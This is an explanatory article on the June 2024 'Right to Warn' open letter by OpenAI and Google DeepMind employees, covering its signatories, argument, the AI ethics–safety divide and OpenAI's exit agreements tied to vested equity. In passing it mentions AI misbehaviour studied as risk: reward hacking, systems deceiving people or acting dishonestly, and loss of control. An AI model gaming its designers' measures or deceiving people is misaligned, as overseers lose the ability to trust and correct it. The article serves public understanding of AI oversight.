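# The June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees

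## OpenAI in spring 2024 and the two communities of AI critics

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of dangers from the technology they had helped to build, and asked AI companies to commit to four principles protecting employees who speak about those dangers. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. OpenAI had lost both heads of its long-term safety team three weeks earlier. The letter's readers included critics of AI who had been arguing with each other for more than a year over which dangers matter most.

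### What insiders know and what they stand to lose

The signatories described themselves as employees of "frontier AI companies" but didn't define the phrase. It usually refers to companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can hold a conversation, write a program and summarise a contract. Examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's history is unusual among them. According to OpenAI (2023), it began in 2015 as a nonprofit and restructured in 2019 so that it could raise capital, with the nonprofit's board still governing the business. It says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits everyone.

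Outsiders can use these companies' products and read what the companies choose to publish. The signatories claimed that the companies keep much other information private, including what their systems can and cannot do, whether protective measures are adequate, and how likely various harms are. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, but an episode from the same spring illustrates it. Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for its research. The team's existence was public, but only insiders could know about this shortage. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* preserves his statement.

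Confidential information is any non-public information about a company, even if it has no commercial value, such as internal discussions or a safety team's share of the computing power. Trade secrets are a narrower category of information whose secrecy gives the company a competitive advantage, such as an unpublished method of training models. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract that forbids negative statements about a company, even true ones based on public facts. An employee who has promised only confidentiality may call the company reckless but may not reveal the memo that convinced her. If she has signed a non-disparagement agreement, she may not call it reckless.

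Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher and later one of the letter's organisers, signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined the company but refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, quotes a comment in which he described himself as "still not completely free to speak".

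A whistleblower, in the broad sense, is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a board, a regulator, another outside body or the public. Retaliation is punishment for speaking up, such as dismissal, a lawsuit, exclusion from work or loss of equity, which matters most here. Startups pay their staff partly in shares that employees earn over time, and the shares they have already earned are their vested equity. The journalist Piper (2024) pointed out in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that this equity can be worth far more than the salary. Kokotajlo put the stake he expected to forfeit at about 85% of his family's net worth. A company cannot dismiss someone who has already left, but it can still put pressure on them if it can take away their vested equity.

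### AI ethics and AI safety

Outside critics of AI companies fall roughly into two communities. AI ethics researchers mainly study present harms, such as discrimination by automated decision systems. AI safety researchers mainly study severe future harms, above all loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the two communities as often opposing camps with some overlapping concerns, and the research field around them as highly fractured in 2023.

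Even the term "AI safety" is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad definition, preventing any harm from AI, with a narrower one, preventing only catastrophes from future systems. Under the narrower definition, specialists in present harms are left out when politicians deliberate about AI safety, and developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

AI safety and AI ethics have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people as a threat to human existence. Engineers later turned that worry into research problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its designers' measure without doing what they wanted. The effective altruism movement, which treats preventing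 existential catastrophe as a long-term moral priority, has heavily influenced the field. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Where a safety researcher might see a badly specified objective, an ethics researcher is more likely to see historical inequality built into a system and scaled up, and to ask whose interests the objective represents. Safety researchers therefore seek technical guarantees, while ethics researchers favor regulation and the participation of affected people.

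The two communities disagree about priorities. Critics of AI safety argue that money, talent and attention are limited, and that devoting them to an improbable future catastrophe takes them away from people whom AI systems already harm, many of them from marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Engineers complain that AI ethics' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but don't provide a specification that anyone can build into a model.

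The dispute became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others, who were unhappy with the citation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said, as quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributed the harms to the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

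Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who endorsed the employees' letter a year later.

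The sentence that the executives signed mentions no risk from AI short of extinction, such as bias, misinformation or inequality. However, its organisers acknowledged a "broad spectrum" of important and urgent risks in a preamble, and explained that they wanted to make the most severe ones easier to talk about. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that society must also address harms people already feel.

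Bender told Vice that the statement looked like "a media stunt". She thought it made the companies' technology seem more powerful than it is and drew attention away from the damage already under way. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher, a machine-learning researcher and a computer scientist, gave a more careful reply in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger lies further off, beyond some scientific advance that nobody can predict, then risks already here deserve more weight. They also expected a reckless or malicious person using AI to do serious damage long before an autonomous system could, and they distrusted regulatory proposals from the industry leaders best placed to gain power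 through the technology.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, since a distant danger may still need early preparation. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had argued this in the press release, citing pandemics, which the public ignored before COVID-19. The suspicion about motives is harder to answer, because the people warning of extinction included those selling AI.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about existential threats, immediate harms or AI's benefits; a control group read none. Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate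 harms, which participants thought more likely than existential threats throughout. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. These findings weigh against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion, but its proponents worry at least as much about funding and researchers' time, which the experiments did not test.

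Two studies have tried to measure the split between AI ethics and AI safety research. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by their vocabulary and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people on the same side. Yet among authors with at least two papers, about half had used terms from both vocabularies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that 95.4% did not engage substantively with the other field. (Kasirzadeh signed the 2023 extinction statement.) Much of this is probably ordinary specialisation, since researchers writing about robots' reward signals have little reason to discuss facial recognition. Few papers rejected the other field's framing outright, though ethics papers did so more often (1.48%) than safety papers (0.34%).

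Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share concerns, including opaque systems, missing information about training data and inadequate governance. A demand that companies let employees speak is close to these shared concerns.

### From the board crisis to the letter

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and co-leader of the superalignment team, was on the board and took part in the decision. By 21 November, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, two interim chief executives had served and Altman had returned. Most of the board resigned. Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part and was then mostly absent from the company.

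The episode damaged an argument OpenAI had made for itself. Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The board did fire him, but it could not stop him from returning within a week. Anyone who had counted on the nonprofit's directors to restrain the business now had reason to look for another check.

Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance and on forecasting the course of AI, left in April 2024. He wrote online that he left because of "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as quoted by Gizmodo. On 11 May he confirmed in a forum comment that he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement.

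OpenAI presented a new talking model, GPT-4o, on 13 May. The next day Sutskever announced his departure in friendly terms, and Leike left with a two-word message, "I resigned." On 17 May Leike explained his resignation, writing that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

That same day the news site Vox published Piper's first report on OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred departing employees from ever criticising the company and put their vested equity at risk if they refused to sign. The agreements were a possible explanation for why former employees had said so little. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement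 Clauses* (2024) reported.

The confidentiality promises employees made when they joined remained in force. Over the following days, Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, helped bring together a group of current and former colleagues, six of whom signed anonymously. The group published its letter on 4 June, eighteen days after the Vox report.

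## What the letter says, who signed it and how its argument runs

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* fits on two printed pages without its notes. The signatories first say they believe AI could bring "unprecedented benefits to humanity". They then describe risks that "range from the further entrenchment of existing inequalities, to manipulation and misinformation" and "to the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". They add that AI companies, governments and other experts have all acknowledged these risks. All nine of the letter's notes support that last claim, three for each group.

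### The nine notes

The first three notes, preserved in a PDF copy of the letter from the day after publication, quote frontier AI companies. OpenAI had warned of misuse, "drastic accidents" and societal disruption, and had promised to operate as if the risks were existential. Anthropic had written that the consequences could be dire if a system much more competent than human experts pursued goals that conflicted with people's interests. It also listed problems it had already encountered, including toxicity, bias and dishonesty. Google DeepMind thought it plausible that future systems could carry out cyberattacks, deceive people or develop weapons, and that they might do harm without anyone intending it.

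Notes 4 to 6 cite governments. The US government warned of fraud, discrimination, disinformation, worker displacement and risks to national security. The British government feared that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands, and that people could misuse it for disinformation, cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Note 6 cites the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of an international summit in Britain in November 2023. The letter's signatories count 29 countries as represented there. The Bletchley Declaration describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

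The remaining notes are public statements by experts and campaigners. One came from the community around FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and had more than 250 signatories. They were concerned about biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare, and about language models that make manipulation worse. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, and the Future of Life Institute had jointly warned of algorithmic bias, disinformation, the erosion of democracy and lost jobs, and said that larger risks were near. Note 9 is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

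This selection draws on both AI ethics and AI safety, and Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, said he hoped for support from both fields. It supports the claims about some risks better than others. The government passages, all excerpts from longer documents, support the claims about discrimination, disinformation and weapons, but none of them mentions loss of control. Support for that risk comes only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and support for the risk of extinction comes only from the Center for AI Safety.

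### The argument in seven steps

The signatories hope that scientists, policymakers and the public can guide the companies well enough to reduce the risks. The rest of their text explains why this requires employees who can speak. Slightly rearranged, the argument is as follows:

1. AI companies hold substantial non-public information about how risky their systems are.
2. They have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society.
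3. They have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and specially designed forms of corporate governance aren't enough to change this.
4. As long as governments don't oversee them effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
5. Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself.
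6. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much, because it focuses on illegal acts and many of the risks are not yet subject to regulation. Some of the signatories also fear retaliation.
7. Companies should therefore commit to four principles.

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that prohibit risk-related criticism, or interfere with anyone's vested equity because of such criticism. Under the second, it would provide a verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Under the third, it would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets. Under the fourth, it would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed.

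The signatories left "risk-related" undefined. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, a commentary by William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future. The letter's demands are also narrower than Roose's *New York Times* report might suggest. He wrote that the group wanted an end to non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements, but the signatories accepted that companies may protect trade secrets and that anyone reporting a concern should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

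### How well the steps hold

The signatories cite no evidence for any of the seven steps, so a reader has to test them against what came out elsewhere.

The claim about non-public knowledge was tested within days. Kokotajlo told Roose that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before release, but Kokotajlo said Microsoft had not waited for its approval. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had run an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

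Nobody outside the two companies could have settled that dispute, and even Microsoft's spokesman got it wrong at first. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a late 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kokotajlo said that GPT-4 wasn't dangerous and that the Indian tests hadn't hurt anyone. He objected that the companies had broken their own procedure and told no one.

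The technology journalist Casey Newton, writing before Microsoft's reversal, found the group's charges thin. In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Newton (2024) complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their worries to particular products and decisions, and have little to say about what safe development would look like. He also recognized that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. This is a difficulty for the argument, because if contracts prevent employees from giving evidence, outsiders cannot distinguish an employee who knows something alarming from one who has nothing to report.

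Three months after the letter, Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that there had been long periods when he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The signatories had this kind of information in mind, since it concerns protective measures and no customer could discover it by using ChatGPT. But Kokotajlo said on another podcast, as Gazetteer SF reported, that public information is enough to understand the dangers of AGI. Insiders are needed for the narrower task of finding out whether a particular company's safeguards work and whether it follows them.

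The signatories' doubt about special governance structures was plausible after OpenAI's board failed to keep Altman out. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025), in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers an explanation that also applies to Anthropic. Both companies had limited shareholders' power but left their missions open to pressure from "superstakeholders", people and firms with large stakes in a startup's future profits. AI startups are particularly exposed to this pressure because they depend on scarce talent and on the resources of large technology companies.

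This explanation casts doubt on the idea that employees can hold the companies to account, because employees with large equity stakes are themselves superstakeholders. In November 2023 the vast majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and Newton pointed out that the company's commercial prospects could make their equity worth millions. The typical employee may therefore want oversight no more than the typical executive does.

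However, the argument requires only a minority of employees to speak up. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who published a set of transparency proposals with Kokotajlo in 2024, estimated on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that about 250 people really matter at these companies. He described whistleblower protection as a bet that many of them have integrity and that their employers can't do without them. Kokotajlo agreed that such protection was worth advocating but called it "definitely not a total solution", since a company could push out likely whistleblowers or keep them away from important decisions.

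The signatories overstated their case when they wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, replied that staff had always been free to discuss the risks of AGI in public, with the support of the companies' leaders, as long as they kept confidential information private. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who collected this and other reactions in *OpenAI #8*, doubted that confidentiality was the only limit, because current OpenAI employees did not talk in public as if it were. But Achiam had a point, since Kokotajlo could tell the *New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. He could not safely describe the internal decisions that had led him to distrust his employer, though, and a warning is easy to dismiss without such details.

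Contracts are only one reason for silence. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to work at the AI evaluator METR, listed three pressures against public criticism: confidentiality, the companies' informal power, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Companies can use their informal power to make life harder for a critic's colleagues, or they can become less keen on joint research. Better contracts would only partly restrain that power and would not change researchers' wish to be neutral.

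The claim about whistleblower law has met less resistance. Bullock and Arnold (2025) quoted it in their legal analysis of the subject. Kokotajlo summarized it for TIME, saying that the industry "is not really regulated", so companies could do many dangerous things without breaking any rule.

### Why ask for voluntary commitments?

The letter's conclusion fits awkwardly with its premises, because the signatories believe that companies will avoid oversight if they can but ask those same companies to accept some voluntarily.

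Hilton answered in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. He said that in 2024 companies reassured the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies kept them. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for evaluating its models for severe risks. Hilton thought the policy was thorough and well drafted, but said that a team under commercial pressure might get too little time to carry it out, and that its members could complain only to the company. On this view, the four principles are a commitment that would let people check whether companies keep their other commitments.

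Saunders gave a different answer: "These are principles, not laws." He said they set a direction for legislation and company policy, and whoever implements them will have to work out the details. But he thought employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company broadly respects them. He called trust "a poor way to relate to any corporation" and did not recommend good faith as a substitute for rules.

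Kokotajlo wanted lawmakers to act as well. He told Roose that a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" should be in charge, instead of a few private companies racing each other in secret. The letter allows for this, since the signatories claim a special role for employees only "so long as there is no effective government oversight". Three of the four principles also name regulators among the recipients of concerns.

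The later actions of the organisers and their allies fit this reading. In his Senate testimony, Saunders asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, a clear point of contact for them, third-party testing before and after a model's release, and an independent oversight body. He attached the letter's full text as an appendix. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kokotajlo favoured an anonymous hotline to the government. He said many employees would report a concern if it were legal but would not break the law to do so, partly from fear of lawsuits and partly on principle.

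A voluntary promise not to retaliate is still worth something, because some breaches cannot be kept secret. If a company sues a former employee or cancels her shares, she knows at once and has good reason to tell people, whereas the public may never hear that a company has quietly shortened its safety tests. Subtler retaliation is harder to detect, because an employee who stops getting invitations to meetings may never learn why. Mowshowitz thought no promise against retaliation would be credible. A company can also withdraw a policy as freely as it adopted it, so the organisers had good reason to want legislation too.

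### The thirteen signatories

The signatories divide as follows by employer and by whether they gave their names:

| | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The five named former employees of OpenAI are Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, while Neel Nanda, previously at Anthropic, still worked there. O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, correctly distinguishes current from former employees. Gazetteer SF described all the OpenAI signatories as former employees, and so missed the telling detail that four people still at OpenAI signed, all anonymously.

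Kokotajlo told Roose that these four feared retaliation. Former employees were uneasy too, although OpenAI had released most of them from their non-disparagement terms twelve days earlier. Two of the seven withheld their names, and Saunders, who gave his, told TIME that he might lose access to vested equity worth millions by giving the interview. The list is decent evidence that people at OpenAI were afraid, but not of whether their fear was justified. The letter doesn't say how anyone verified the six anonymous signatories, so readers have to take the organisers' word for them.

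The list of signatories also can't show how widely their colleagues agreed. Mowshowitz noted that the signatories were a small percentage of OpenAI's present and past staff. They were also not a cross-section. Kokotajlo had worked on governance, Saunders and Wainwright on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and Kumar on AI safety at Google DeepMind. O'Brien reported that several signatories, including Ziegler, had ties to effective altruism. People in governance and safety jobs see more of a company's safeguards than most of their colleagues do, but many of them were probably more worried to begin with. Nobody signed as a current employee of Anthropic, Meta or any other AI company, so the list is also weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

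More insiders may have been discontented than the thirteen who signed. Gazetteer SF reported that about a week after the letter was published, the group's lawyer was representing 15 former OpenAI employees, more than twice the number of former OpenAI employees who had signed.

Numbers like these depend heavily on what employees risk by signing. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). By September the count had passed 1,300, according to a later Fortune report (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the text, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Because employees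 who signed in 2026 were agreeing with their bosses, while the four anonymous OpenAI employees of 2024 were criticising theirs, the difference in numbers is a poor measure of how much opinion had changed.

### Nanda, the endorsers and the lawyer

Nanda was the only current employee of either company to sign under his own name. He signed because he expected AGI to be enormously consequential and possibly an existential threat, so he thought any company trying to build it had to prove itself worthy of public trust. He called a protected right to blow the whistle "a key first step". He said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and no specific criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He also said the letter was not only about OpenAI. Ziegler similarly told O'Brien that he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting all the frontier AI companies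 to increase oversight and transparency.

Nanda's signature therefore supports the four principles but is not evidence of a hidden danger at Google DeepMind. According to AIWI, he still works there and leads a research team. His continued employment is mildly reassuring about the company, although he had not criticised it. Saunders and Ziegler, who had left OpenAI before signing, now work at Anthropic, so signing did not prevent them from working at a frontier AI company.

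Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter but are not among its thirteen signatories. Bengio and Hinton have shared computer science's highest award, and Russell is a Berkeley professor who directs an AI safety research centre. Their endorsement gave the letter scientific standing, but they were not testifying to anything they had seen inside OpenAI. AIWI quotes Russell as calling the letter "quite brave and effective, particularly as it's coming from the inside". He added that OpenAI could no longer expect governments to trust it simply because it had the experts.

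The lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons. He had also advised Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents. After the Vox report in May, he offered Kokotajlo his services for free, and Kokotajlo passed Lessig's name on to others who shared his views.

In an article for CNN that June, which Mowshowitz summarised, Lessig argued that AI could cause a catastrophe and that the workers who build it should therefore be able to warn the public. He pointed out that employees' right to report crimes doesn't help them when their company is doing something dangerous but legal. He called on OpenAI and its competitors to adopt the letter's principles. He also thought that Altman's apology and the return of Kokotajlo's equity had drawn attention away from the company's "legal blunder". Mowshowitz disagreed and thought the story had faded only in the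 way that stories normally do.

Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he was looking at every possible way to win his clients the freedom to speak, "including legislation, or litigation", and he did not rule out suing OpenAI. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), by November 2024 he was calling for more direct government regulation because he considered AI companies ill-equipped to govern themselves. In April 2025 he represented twelve former OpenAI employees, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, who wanted to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune reported that they accused OpenAI in their brief of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them.

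## The first principle: no silence in exchange for earned equity

The first principle covers both non-disparagement agreements and vested equity because, until May 2024, OpenAI let departing employees keep their vested equity only if they promised never to disparage the company.

### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI's employees held units in a holding company called Aestas rather than ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) contains the holding company's rules. A quarter of each grant vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three. Employees at startups tend to assume that vested equity is theirs for good, like salary they have already been paid.

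OpenAI set a further condition. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims", or the company would reduce their units to zero, including the vested ones. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events, such as unpaid wages or unfair dismissal, so an employee who read that line on joining had little reason to expect a promise of silence. But OpenAI had also reserved the right to approve the "form and substance" of the release, so it could decide later what else to put in it.

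She found out what else when she resigned. In the General Release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff, she gave up her right to sue, including over retaliation, and then took on obligations that had nothing to do with lawsuits:

- She would not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner "reasonably calculated" to harm its reputation. This promise had no end date and no exception for true statements.
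- She would keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever" from everyone but her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family.
- She would keep confidential a very wide range of information, including OpenAI's staffing, practices and "philosophies".
- If she broke any of these promises, OpenAI could claim damages, its legal costs and the equity itself.

All she got in return was to keep the units she had already earned. She could still give information to government agencies, but she waived any payment for doing so. Whistleblowers later raised this term with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

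Employees had less time than the 60 days suggests, because the release became void if they did not sign it within seven. Vox, which published the leaked documents on 22 May 2024, described two employees who faced this deadline. One asked for another week to review the papers, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. The other asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Anyone who signed also declared that they were acting voluntarily and without duress.

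Kokotajlo told Roose that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, Kokotajlo wrote that he and his wife had thought hard about it and decided his freedom to speak was worth more. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision. He had resigned in April, so his 60 days would have run out in June. OpenAI reversed its policy in May, and he kept the equity.

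Kokotajlo's refusal to sign also left him free to confirm publicly what OpenAI had asked of him. People who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed, so their colleagues did not know they would be asked to sign it, and outsiders could easily mistake silence for contentment.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, that spring. By his account, he was about to reach his first vesting date, and OpenAI offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed the exit documents. He refused. OpenAI asked both him and Kokotajlo for silence in exchange for equity, but only Kokotajlo had already earned his.

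### Would the agreements have held up?

That difference matters in contract law, where each side normally has to give the other something new. An employee who promises lifelong silence and receives only her own property has a good argument that there was no bargain. OpenAI could have answered that the units were never unconditionally hers, because the rules she accepted with them required a release. The question would then have been whether a "general release of claims" can include a lifelong ban on criticism, which would be a very broad reading of the phrase.

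The lawyers who commented in public were mostly sceptical of the clauses. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", though this was more a comment on normal practice than on whether the clauses were valid. Barnes, who had signed the agreement when she left OpenAI, later took legal advice and learned that the whole of it was unlikely to be enforceable, especially on a strict reading. She wrote this in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the end of May 2024. No court is known to have ruled on the clauses before OpenAI dropped them.

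The post interpreted the text to mean that a former employee could owe unlimited damages for any action that hurt OpenAI's finances. Hilton objected that the clause on "interference" was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships, and a note saying so was added to the post. The wording favours Hilton, since the clause is about relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and the like. He did not defend the ban on disparagement.

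An unenforceable contract can still keep people quiet. A dispute would have gone to private arbitration in San Francisco, with the two sides sharing its cost and the loser paying the winner's lawyers. Someone with a week to decide and most of her wealth at stake would have to be very sure of her legal position to rely on it.

Barnes, however, wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that it had hardly occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity or stop her from selling it. If the agreement influenced her at all, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping promises, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She also assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. The clause may therefore have influenced conscientious people most, whether or not a court would have enforced it.

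### What OpenAI's leaders knew

OpenAI at first denied that there was a problem. After Piper published her report on 17 May, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to OpenAI said they understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

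Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said OpenAI had never used it, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

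The documents that Vox published four days later make both accounts hard to accept. Kwon signed an exit letter telling a departing employee that she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release itself for the company. The holding company's rules, dated 10 April 2023, carry three signatures, all Altman's.

Those rules gave OpenAI several ways to pressure a former employee. It could cancel her units if she did not sign a release. It could remove her as a member if it judged in good faith that her membership was "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel her units at its discretion. It could also buy her out at any time and choose who could sell.

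Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read these passages, which come about fifty pages into a dense legal document. Chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers have prepared. But the power to cancel earned pay is not boilerplate, and if Altman did not know about it, he approved the terms of his employees' pay without understanding them. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the document without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not answer the question. Kwon's position is weaker than Altman's because the letter he signed is short and the condition is in plain language.

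The statement that OpenAI never took back anyone's vested equity may well be true, and nobody has produced a counterexample. It is also what one would expect if the threat worked, since a company has no need to cancel the equity of people who sign.

### Released, or told not to worry

On 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", as Bloomberg quoted it. But the wording on non-disparagement varied from person to person.

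OpenAI emailed Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, to say that it "is releasing" him from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision (the latter usually forbids recruiting former colleagues). Its email to Saunders said that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". OpenAI told Barnes that it would release her from those two provisions in her general release and did not intend to enforce similar ones in other documents she had signed.

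A release ends the obligation, so a former employee who then criticises the company breaks no promise. If the company says only that it does not intend to enforce the promise, the promise remains in place, and the company's plans can change, especially under new management or after a damaging disclosure. A court might hold OpenAI to a written assurance that a former employee had relied on, but she would have to go to court to find out. The difference is greater still for someone like Barnes, who cared about keeping her word, because criticising the company would break her promise even if OpenAI never enforced it.

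Saunders's wording was weaker than Schlatter's but broader, since it applied to the whole agreement, including the clause that kept it secret. Schlatter's release covered only two provisions. He wanted to announce that he was free, but then noticed that he was still barred from acknowledging he had ever been bound. He wrote to OpenAI's human resources department for permission and spoke only after receiving it. He wondered whether he was being pedantic, but the text of the 2024 release supports his caution, because a waiver of one provision did not waive any other unless the company expressly said so.

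Barnes also questioned whether an email from one party could change her agreement, which could be changed only in writing signed by both. Mowshowitz went further and wrote that OpenAI had not revoked the agreements, but had only said it did not intend to enforce them. That is true of Saunders's email but not of Schlatter's.

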